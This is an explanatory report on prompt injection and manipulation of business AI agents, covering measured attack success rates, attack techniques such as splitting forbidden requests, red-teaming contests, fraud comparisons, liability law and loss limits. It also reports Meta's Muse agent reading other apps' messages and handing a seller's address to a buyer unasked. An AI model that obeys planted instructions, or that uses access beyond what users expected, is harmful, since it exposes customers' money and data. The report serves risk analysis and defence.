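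A credible report would also have to explain what the agent did, because a company that uses AI can suffer a serious fraud without anyone manipulating the agent. For example, a thief might steal an employee's password and change a supplier's account number in the accounting system. The agent then correctly pays the account on file, and the money goes to the thief. Or a manager might approve a false invoice, and the agent only schedules the payment.

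Investigators could tell such frauds from thefts through a manipulated agent only if they knew which documents the agent read, where it got the account number and who approved the payment. Thefts through manipulated agents may have happened without any public evidence, but the sums in these stories can't be used to estimate how much companies have lost through their agents.

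## How common are these attacks, and how do they compare with fraud against employees?

Nobody knows what share of business AI agents outsiders have compromised, because there are no reliable counts of successful attacks or of the agents exposed to them. Tests measure how often an attack works under conditions the researchers chose, and incident records include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Fraud against employees is much better documented, with reported losses of billions of dollars a year.

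### How often customers can talk an agent into a concession

A customer who wants a refund they are not owed has a reason to manipulate a shop's agent. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) tested how often such manipulation works. Zhang sent five models the same 100 messages, each pushing the agent to give the customer something against company policy. The messages covered ten kinds of customer service, including an airline's support desk, a hotel's front desk and a bank's chatbot. Two of the five models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, graded every reply from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

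The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on average. They worked most often against DeepSeek v3.2 (26.5%), followed by GPT-5 (22.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (14%), GPT-4o (8.5%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (6.5%). GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that upgrading the model will make its agent harder to manipulate.

Attack success rates varied more by kind of business than by model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline agent and about 28% against the hotel agent. The rates were roughly 13% to 17% for the bank, car dealer and shopping agents, and 6% or less for the healthcare and second-hand marketplace agents. But each business was tested with only ten messages on average, so a single badly worded set of instructions for the airline agent could explain much of the gap. Zhang warns against treating the ranking as universal.

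The most successful technique was to break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and get the agent to put them together, which worked 26.2% of the time. Adding pressure or extra conditions at the end of the message worked 19.3% of the time. Role-play requests and requests disguised with codes or odd formatting each worked 12.3% of the time. Ordering the agent to ignore its instructions worked least often, at 10.2%. However, Zhang labels this last group inconsistently, and it may include some attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions.

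The agents in this test had no tools, so no money moved. An attack counted as a success if the agent wrote that it had approved a refund, even though a real shop's payment software might have blocked it. On the other hand, the test stopped after one reply, and a real customer could keep arguing. The 16% therefore measures how often these models promised things they shouldn't have, not the rate of refund fraud. The grades are also uncertain because both graders marked their own replies along with the others. They ranked the five techniques in the same order, but Zhang recommends checking such grades against a sample marked by people.

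### Old attacks and new ones

A model may resist every attack in a test because its makers have already seen those attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, gave an early example in January 2025. CAISI staff used the AgentDojo tests, which include a simulated office as well as the simulated bank, to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, this model was among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection.

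In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that an attack could not succeed just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including the bank, without being adapted.

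Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% figure doesn't predict what a current agent would do. But the same thing can happen to any model that does well on a fixed test. Zscaler found in July 2026 that 4 of 26 models paid a fraudulent web page, but it tested only one page. An attacker could rewrite that page to try to fool the other 22.

A more recent test let attackers adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published in early 2026, describes a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

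This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the contestants made an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. Even if only one attempt in 5,000 had worked, they would have had about a 98% chance of breaking any given model at least once. The differences between the models are more useful to a company choosing one. CAISI reported that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and that more capable models were not always safer. The contest doesn't show how the newer models that companies have since adopted would have done.

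### A low rate and a persistent attacker

Suppose an attack on the online kitchenware shop's agent works 0.5% of the time, and the attacker tries it 500 times. Each attempt has a 99.5% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 8%. The attacker therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if p is the chance that one attempt works and n is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

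1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts, each with a 0.5% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 500 | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If the agent can read the whole customer database, one successful attempt in 500 may be enough for an attacker to steal the records.

An attacker could also try once at each of 500 shops. The chance of at least one success is still 92%, but each shop's own risk is only 0.5%. A rate low enough to reassure the owner of one shop may still make the attack worthwhile for the criminal. The maker of the agents has to consider the risk across all 500 shops.

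Real attempts are not fully independent. Sending the same message to the same model 500 times may never work if the model always detects it, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts. When CAISI tried five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average probably stopped at 80% because the five attacks asked for very different things. The agent often ran a malicious program when told to, but seldom carried out a long series of steps to steal files and demand a ransom. Repeating an attack helps only if it works some of the time. A company using the formula should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of harm, since an average that includes harmless emails is a poor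 estimate of the risk to its customer database.

### What gets into an incident database

Two public databases try to record AI incidents outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news articles about harm from AI. Both depend mostly on what journalists and security firms publish, so an attack that nobody writes about is unlikely to appear in either.

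However, the monitor can list a demonstration as if it had victims. The OECD has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly lead to harm, and demonstrations with no victims belong there. But an article about a demonstration often moves quickly from what the researchers did to what a criminal could do, and software can fail to separate the two. This may be why the monitor listed ShareLeak and PipeLeak as exploited.

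The AI Incident Database words its entry on the Grok theft cautiously, but that caution is lost when someone counts entries to measure a trend. The count could rise because criminals have become more active, more researchers are looking for flaws, or journalists have become more interested.

Companies may also keep quiet about an attack because admitting that a stranger fooled their agent could lose them customers. The law doesn't always require them to disclose it, and they may not even notice a leak. Security firms, however, may win customers by publishing demonstrations. The public record therefore probably underrepresents thefts relative to demonstrations, but nobody can say by how much.

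### Damage without an attacker

AI agents can also do damage when nobody attacks them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data-security firm Cyera, counts 188 such cases, far more than the few confirmed thefts through manipulated agents. This is unsurprising, because a mistake doesn't require a criminal and the company often notices it quickly. The 188 cases don't show how common attacks are. They also don't give a rate of mistakes, because that would require knowing how many agents were running and for how long. Cyera sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

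It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has leaked anything. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, describes one such case. Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers, had been sending an employee who was testing it weather and tide information for fishing trips. One day it added the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. The employee had never given Muse any bank details and feared that it was passing on somebody else's. The story that spread in November 2026 was that Muse had given a tester strangers' bank balances.

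Other employees reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them. Paul could not establish whether the bank balances were real. Muse gave them to the cent, but this proves little, because a language model can invent exact figures. If the balances were real, Meta had a serious data leak without any attacker, but if Muse made them up, it confused one user and exposed nobody's account.

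The same investigation found better evidence of a different problem, which was that Muse could read messages in other apps. It had reminded another employee to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although the employee did not recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities. The user had granted these permissions when setting up Muse, but probably did not expect it to use them this way.

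An agent can also give personal data to an outsider without being compromised. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, described a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Meta's agent Muse, without being tricked, agreed a price with a buyer, gave them the seller's address and arranged a pickup. The seller, Matt Robb, did not realise anyone was coming. Meta began investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already authorised its actions.

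### The bribed support staff at Coinbase

Human support staff have access to the same kinds of records as AI agents, and criminals can pay them to copy the data. Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to steal customer data. The theft did not involve an AI agent.

The workers did not expose any passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals wanted the customers' details so that they could pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused to pay and offered a reward of the same amount for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

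The breach notice published by the State of Maine lists 69,461 affected people, more than three times the 20,225 Instagram users Meta gave as its upper limit. The notice dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, four and a half months later. Meta took at least six weeks to discover the abuse of its support assistant.

Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that it had detected the improper access while monitoring its systems. But Paganini (2025), in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, reports that the ransom demand arrived the same day, 11 May, and that Coinbase had caught support staff looking at data without authorisation in earlier months and dismissed them. The company seems to have caught individual workers before it understood that they were part of one campaign.

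Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 Coinbase estimated repairs and repayments to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected. No known theft through a deceived AI agent has cost nearly as much.

The hackers who targeted Coinbase also approached other outsourcing companies, in some cases successfully, a person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025). Criminals can therefore reuse a method against people too, although they must find and pay more workers at each new company. Those workers also risk arrest. In December 2025, police in India arrested a former Coinbase support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). That risk presumably deters some people from taking bribes, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from following a planted instruction.

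### False invoices and human clerks

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive, sometimes from a hijacked mailbox, and asks an employee to send money to a new account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

The Grok thief took somewhat more, at market value, than the average loss in one of these complaints. The true total for email fraud is probably higher than the FBI's figure, which includes only reported losses. An unknown number of victims never report the fraud, according to CyberScoop.

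Surveys reach some of the companies that don't report fraud to the FBI. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for people who manage companies' money, surveyed 465 of them in January 2026. According to AFP (2026), 76% of their organisations faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, and 74% faced business email compromise.

Many of these attempts failed. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud, 48% of those with annual revenue below $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of the larger ones. AFP's press release, *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), omits the condition, so these figures sound like shares of all companies. When organisations that experienced no fraud are included, about a third of the smaller ones and half of the larger ones lost money. Of the organisations that experienced fraud, 30% recovered more than three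 quarters of what they had lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

One respondent described a fraud that could just as easily have happened to an AI agent. A criminal took over a supplier's mailbox, sent false invoices and asked for payment to a different bank account. The invoices passed every normal approval step, and somebody entered the new account number before the treasury department could confirm it.

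Another company avoided a loss by luck. A criminal posing as a client emailed new bank details. An employee called to check them, but used the phone number in that email. The company's system then failed to save the new details, so the payment went to the right account. When the criminal complained, the company sent another payment, which was returned because the new account could not accept wire transfers.

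The usual defence is to call the supplier on a number from the company's own records. In the survey, 94% of organisations had adopted this rule, and 63% rated it very effective. An agent needs the same kind of independent record.

AFP also states that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed. Comparing this with the 16% in Zhang's test does not show that agents do slightly better than employees. AFP does not explain how it arrived at its figure, and an employee who deletes a suspicious email may never report it as an attempt, which would make the success rate look higher. Success in Zhang's test also meant only that the attacker got a favourable reply.

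These statistics could already include frauds against AI agents, recorded under other categories. The FBI has no crime type for them, and AFP's list of sources of fraud doesn't include manipulated agents. If a false invoice fooled a company's agent, the company would probably report it as invoice fraud or business email compromise. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, but these concern criminals who use AI to commit fraud. In the AFP survey, 14% of organisations that had experienced payments fraud reported an unknown or undetermined source for some of it. A few of these cases could involve compromised agents, though older kinds of fraud more likely explain most of them.

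### Are agents easier to defraud than people?

The strongest reason to think so is that many companies use the same agent. A trick that fools one clerk may still make the next one suspicious, whereas ForcedLeak and the missing check at Meta each put many customers at risk at once. Even agents running on different models can share weaknesses. In the Gray Swan contest, CAISI found families of attacks that worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones.

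An agent also works faster than a clerk and at any hour, so it can answer hundreds of strangers overnight, when there may be no colleague around to notice a problem. A clerk who kept getting strange requests for the customer list would probably tell somebody by the second request, but an agent may not remember earlier conversations and so may treat the 500th attempt like the first.

Agents have some advantages over employees, but these are smaller than they first appear. Nobody can bribe an agent, which would have made the Coinbase theft much harder. This matters less for payments, because of the organisations in the AFP survey that experienced fraud, only 3% named a malicious insider as a source. Companies also need people to set up their agents, and criminals can bribe those people. In Varonis's Rogue Agent demonstration, someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take over neighbouring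 ones.

A company can keep a complete record of what its agent read and which tools it called, which is much better evidence after a fraud than a clerk's memory of a phone call. But the company has to choose to keep those records and review them. Google's logs did not record the code change in Rogue Agent, and a leak like ForcedLeak can look like ordinary work even in a full record.

Agents' main advantage over employees is that a vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as Salesforce could with the route used in ForcedLeak. Companies have been teaching employees about false invoices for years and still lose billions of dollars to this fraud. However, a fix to an agent stops only the attacks it covers, as SalesBleed showed, and may not protect agents that customers have built themselves.

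So far, criminals have taken far more money by deceiving employees than by deceiving agents, but many more people than agents have been making payments, and criminals have had decades to practise on people. A fair comparison would require sending the same false invoices to clerks and agents with the same spending limits and the same rule about calling the supplier. Without such a test, there is little basis for saying which is safer for paying a single invoice. Agents carry a greater risk of many losses at once, because one successful method can work at every company that uses the same product until somebody fixes the flaw.

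## Who bears the loss, and who must be told?

A company whose AI agent leaks personal data usually has to tell a regulator, and sometimes the people affected. When an agent pays a thief, the loss falls on the customer or the bank, depending mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. A company that loses its own secrets may not have to notify anyone, and may have little chance of compensation. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with people in mind, and no court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an outsider manipulates an AI agent.

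### Personal data and the 72-hour deadline

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration, destruction or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition applies regardless of method, so it covers customer records that a deceived agent emails to a stranger as well as records on a stolen laptop.

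Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* sets out the current rule. The company must notify its data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A leaked list of work email addresses might not pose a high risk, but the kettle customer's phone number, address and complaint might, because a thief could use them for a convincing scam call.

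Under European regulators' guidance, a company counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that discovers an old leak can therefore still meet the reporting deadline, although the regulator may ask why nobody noticed sooner. A supplier that handles data for a company must tell it about a breach promptly, but the company reports to the regulator. After a theft of supplier tokens like the one at Drift, each affected customer must work out its own duties.

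The European Commission proposed looser rules for reporting data breaches in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a 96-hour deadline. According to TrustArc, companies would have to notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk, the same test that now applies to notifying individuals. The proposal was still in committee in summer 2026, so companies should plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

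The US has no federal breach notification law covering every business, but each state has its own law. These laws typically apply to a name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, so a leak of names and deal sizes may require no notice. California's law also covers a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account. Since January 2026, it has generally given companies 30 days to tell residents.

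Meta told Maine and Vermont about the Instagram takeovers five days after discovering them, according to Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). For any European victims, a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have expired two days before Meta told the states.

### Does a researchers' demonstration count as a breach?

A demonstration that uses only invented records is not a personal data breach, because nobody's data has leaked. Zenity's test on its replica of the McKinsey agent, which used a Salesforce testing environment, is one example.

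Researchers who test a live system and see a real customer's record without the company's permission have gained unauthorised access, whatever their motives. If they reported the flaw and deleted the data, the company may conclude that there is no real risk and not notify the regulator. But the GDPR still requires it to record the breach internally.

It is harder to say what a company should do when researchers reveal a flaw that was open for months and the company can't tell from its logs whether anyone else used it. The best argument for notifying people is that the company is responsible for the security of their data, and poor records shouldn't excuse it from warning them. One argument against is that the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers disclosures and access that happened, not ones that could have happened. Another is that people would soon ignore the warnings if companies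 reported every serious software flaw.

The narrower reading fits the text better, but a company can't use it as a reason not to investigate. Strange leads in the CRM or unexplained edits to an agent could show that a possible leak probably happened. No known court ruling addresses this point for a compromised AI agent, and US state laws differ on whether access alone is enough or the intruder must have acquired the data.

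### Did the customer authorise the payment?

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank must then bear most or all of the loss. A consumer who makes the transfer herself normally has no such protection, even if a criminal lied to her about who would receive the money.

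Suppose an American customer gives an AI agent her online banking login and asks it to pay her water bill. A criminal has changed the account number on the bill, and the agent sends him $120.

The bank can point to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on people who act for a customer. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. She remains liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies this reasoning to AI agents and calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled".

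The customer can reply that a criminal caused the payment and that she never gave him authority. The same commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it got the means of access by fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* extend this to a thief who steals a consumer's login from another company, or who hacks her phone and pays with her mobile wallet. She could argue that the criminal controlled her agent just as a hacker might control her phone.

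Her difficulty is that the criminal never obtained her login but tricked the agent that already had it, which looks more like tricking the customer herself. The bank's argument is therefore stronger when the agent pays a bill she asked it to pay, and hers is stronger when hidden text makes the agent empty her savings account, because nobody with authority asked for that transfer. Goodwin's summary states its conclusion too confidently for the second case, since it covers agents that overstep their instructions but not outsiders who take control of them.

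| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a genuine bill and pays too much | The customer, because she gave it access |
| A false account number on a bill redirects the payment | Probably the customer |
| Hidden text makes the agent empty the savings account | Unsettled |
| A thief steals the login from the agent's supplier and uses it | The bank, within the limits on the customer's liability |
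| A caller impersonates the customer to the bank's own agent and makes a transfer | The bank, within the same limits |

Those limits depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem. She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen a card, code or other means of access. After that, she may owe up to $500 (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). In one of Benton's examples, a customer discovers a card theft on Monday, the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer calls the bank on Friday. Because she waited, she owes $500 instead of $50.

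If nobody stole a means of access, the customer owes nothing for unauthorised transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing one. She can be fully liable for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. An agent that wrongly tells her a bill was paid could easily keep her from reporting the theft in time, especially if it keeps paying the criminal every month.

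Credit cards give her another way to get money back. Goodwin explains that a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that she did not accept, and that the merchant usually bears the loss. This helps if a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, but not if money goes to a thief by bank transfer.

### Can a bank put the whole risk on its customer?

Several large US banks tried to make customers responsible for what their third-party AI agents do in November 2026. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reported that Citibank's new terms treat everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes similar terms from Wells Fargo, which took effect on 24 November and treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

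Some banks also want to keep the agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported in October that Citi did not let outside agents log in to customer accounts. Bank of America was limiting agents while it worked out who should be liable for the payments they authorise. The new terms therefore matter most for customers who share their login anyway.

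The CFPB's answers to banks state that no agreement can take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, and that a customer's negligence does not increase her liability. So if a thief steals her login from the agent's supplier, a clause holding her responsible for the hack probably isn't enforceable. But the clause may make no difference if the law already treats the payment as authorised. A payment that someone tricks the agent into making falls between these two cases.

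PYMNTS reported on 8 December 2026 that California was examining whether banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*). Law360 reported that financial lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection laws in court (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

### When the company's own agent pays

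A business has much less protection. Goodwin explains that Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders. If the bank and the business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the business, even if the business didn't authorise it.

If an American company's accounts agent pays a $34,000 invoice with a criminal's account number on it, the company will probably bear the loss, because the agent logged in to the bank with the company's credentials and passed every check. Article 4A has an exception for fraud that began outside the business, but the exception doesn't apply if the criminal worked through someone the company had entrusted with payments, or got access from a source the company controlled. Lawyers could argue over whether software counts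 as "someone", but the bank would answer that the order came from the company's own system.

The supplier's name on the payment may not help either, because the receiving bank can generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

The company has a better claim if the bank ignored a restriction the two had agreed in writing, such as a ban on payments to new accounts. It could also argue that the security procedure was not commercially reasonable for a customer whose software sends payments without human approval. That argument depends on what the bank knew, so it would be weak if the company never told the bank about the agent.

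The genuine supplier will still want its $34,000. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had paid a hacker after receiving false instructions from the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud. A court could ask the same question when an agent is involved, comparing a supplier that lost control of its mailbox with a customer whose agent changed the bank details without calling anyone.

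### Britain refunds some authorised payments

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into authorising a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but not larger companies. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable.

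It is unclear how these rules apply when a criminal deceives a customer's AI agent. They cover cases where a criminal deceives the customer, and a bank could argue that only software was deceived. The customer's best answer is that the agent was acting for her, so deceiving it was a way of deceiving her. If the bank insists that she did not make the payment, she can claim a refund under the separate rules for unauthorised transactions. It would seem unfair for the bank to avoid both sets of rules by calling the payment authorised under one and unauthorised under the other, but no known decision has settled this.

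A new EU Payment Services Regulation, which the European Parliament and Council agreed in November 2025, may help some victims. According to the law firm Linklaters, the deal treats a transaction as unauthorised, and makes the payment provider liable, if a fraudster initiates or changes it. Suppose a criminal replaces the account number on a bill and the customer's agent pays it. The customer could argue that the criminal changed the transaction. The bank could answer that the criminal changed only the bill, and that the bank made the payment the agent ordered.

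The new rules do not yet apply. Finologee, a supplier of payment software, expected the EU to publish the regulation in the second half of 2026 and most of it to apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be 2028 at the earliest. Until then, existing EU rules provide refunds for unauthorised payments but no general right to a refund when a criminal tricks a customer into paying.

### Business secrets and "reasonable measures"

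Under US federal law, a company can sue over a stolen trade secret only if it took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret and the information is valuable because others don't know it. EU law has a similar test. A wholesale price or a private renewal risk score could qualify if the company limits who can see it.

If a rival extracts the shop's £21 kettle price from its customer-service agent, the shop can argue that the law requires only reasonable protection. It has a good case if it limited the agent's access and the rival used hidden instructions to get around the limits. US law also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a rival who posed as the hotel chain would have a weaker defence.

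The rival would reply that the shop had put its price list behind a chat window open to the public. Security specialists have warned for years that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and in the Salesforce researchers' tests, agents with ordinary instructions almost never refused requests for confidential information. If the agent gave the price to anyone who politely asked, the rival would probably win this argument. Telling the agent to keep a secret is some protection, but a court may expect the shop to remove information the agent doesn't need.

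In one such dispute, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. This was an unproven allegation, and it concerned the AI product's own instructions rather than a customer's contract.

Once a thief has published a company's secrets, as happened with Huntress's prices and sales notes, suing the thief may achieve little. The company can still sue a competitor who knew, or had reason to know, that the information was stolen. But the company would need evidence that the competitor used the information, and a slightly lower bid would be weak evidence of that.

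If its contract with the shop makes the price confidential, the hotel chain can itself sue for breach of contract without proving that the price is a trade secret. The shop has little excuse if it promised outright not to disclose the price, but if it promised only to take reasonable care, it can argue that the attack was too sophisticated to stop. The hotel chain would still have to prove the loss the leak caused. Such contracts often require notice of a leak too, so the shop may have to tell the hotel chain even when it has no duty to tell the public.

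### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot did not involve an attacker. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the website, customers could not apply after they had travelled, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

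In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

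The decision makes it hard for a company to blame its agent as if it were a separate party, but it does not settle what happens when an outsider manipulates the agent. Moffatt was an honest customer who believed a false statement. Someone who tricks the kettle shop's agent into promising a refund knows the promise is wrong, so they can't claim to have reasonably relied on it.

A customer whose data the agent leaked never relied on anything it wrote, so she would instead have to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care against the attacker and that this caused her harm. She could argue that the shop chose to let strangers talk to software with access to her records when the danger was well known. The shop could answer that a criminal caused the leak and that it had followed its vendor's security advice. Her argument would be easy to make in a case like Meta's, where an email check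 was missing, and much harder if a new attack had got past several sound defences.

The decision also has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. Rivers did not rule on whether a contract could have protected the airline, because Air Canada failed to submit the terms it relied on.

### The business, the platform and the model maker

The business that deploys an agent is the easiest party to hold responsible because it chose the tools, deals with the customer, and under the GDPR normally decides how to use the personal data. It makes more sense to hold the platform vendor responsible when the flaw was in its own software and customers could not have fixed it, as with Rogue Agent. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes data for a business can owe compensation if it broke its own security duties.

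The argument over PipeLeak therefore has legal consequences. If Salesforce is right that the problem lay in how customers configured their agents, a victim has more reason to blame the business that deployed the agent. If the product was unsafe in ordinary use, that business has a better argument for passing the cost back to Salesforce.

The model maker is usually the hardest party to hold liable. It may have no contract with the victim, and it can argue that it warned customers about prompt injection and did not choose the agent's tools. A victim's best reply is that the company sold the model for use in agents while knowing about the weakness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or leaks of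 private information, so few victims of a compromised service or payment agent could use it.

For a consumer's payment agent, Goodwin thinks the main uncertainty is whether the user or the company that provides the agent bears the loss. Visa requires agent providers to verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. A provider that follows these rules may avoid Visa's penalties, but the user can still sue it if the agent exceeds those limits. The case may then depend on the records, which show whether the user didn't specify a payee or the agent ignored a clear instruction.

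#### What the contract lets a business recover

Vendors' standard contracts often limit how much of a loss a business can recover. A common clause caps the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. If the shop pays £6,000 a year for its agent and a flaw in the platform costs it £80,000, it may recover no more than £6,000. Larger customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

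The cap on the vendor's liability binds the shop but usually not its customers, who never signed the contract. They can claim their full loss from the shop, which must bear whatever it can't recover from the vendor. AI companies' promises to defend their customers in court don't cover this loss if they are limited to copyright and other intellectual property claims, as many are.

#### Whether insurance covers a deceived agent

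Companies may have cyber insurance for the cost of a data breach and crime insurance for stolen money. Crime policies often separate computer fraud, in which someone breaks into or manipulates a system, from social engineering, in which someone deceives an employee. They tend to pay much less for social engineering. Deceiving an AI agent fits both descriptions, so how much the company recovers could depend mostly on which category applies.

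US courts have disagreed about whether computer-fraud insurance covers payments that employees were tricked into making. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an appeals court denied coverage after criminals emailed false bank details and employees approved the payments. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court allowed coverage for a $4.8 million loss because the criminals had manipulated the company's email system to make their messages look genuine. A company whose AI agent paid a false invoice would have a better argument than Apache did, because the criminal's text acted directly on a computer and no employee made the decision. The insurer would reply that the agent had permission to make payments and that nobody broke into a computer system.

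Some insurers are also excluding claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the change should affect few payment thefts. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A business with that exclusion could lose its cover for a customer's lawsuit over a compromised agent, even if its separate crime policy still paid for the stolen money.

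## What limits the damage once an agent is compromised?

Limits enforced by ordinary software still work when an attacker controls the model's decisions. A company can cap the agent's payments, restrict which records it can reach and make the agent easy to shut down. These limits take staff time, delay honest customers or prevent the agent from finishing some of its work, so the company has to decide how much loss it can tolerate.

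### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose a wholesaler's accounts agent can make up to 40 payments an hour, each of up to $2,000. An attacker takes control of it, and the company needs six hours to notice and stop the payments. The most the attacker can take is

payments per hour × hours until detection × cap per payment

or 40 × 6 × $2,000 = $480,000.

| Change | Calculation | Most the attacker can take |
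|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 6 × $2,000 | $480,000 |
| Cap of $500 per payment | 40 × 6 × $500 | $120,000 |
| Detection within one hour | 40 × 1 × $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | 40 × 1 × $500 | $20,000 |
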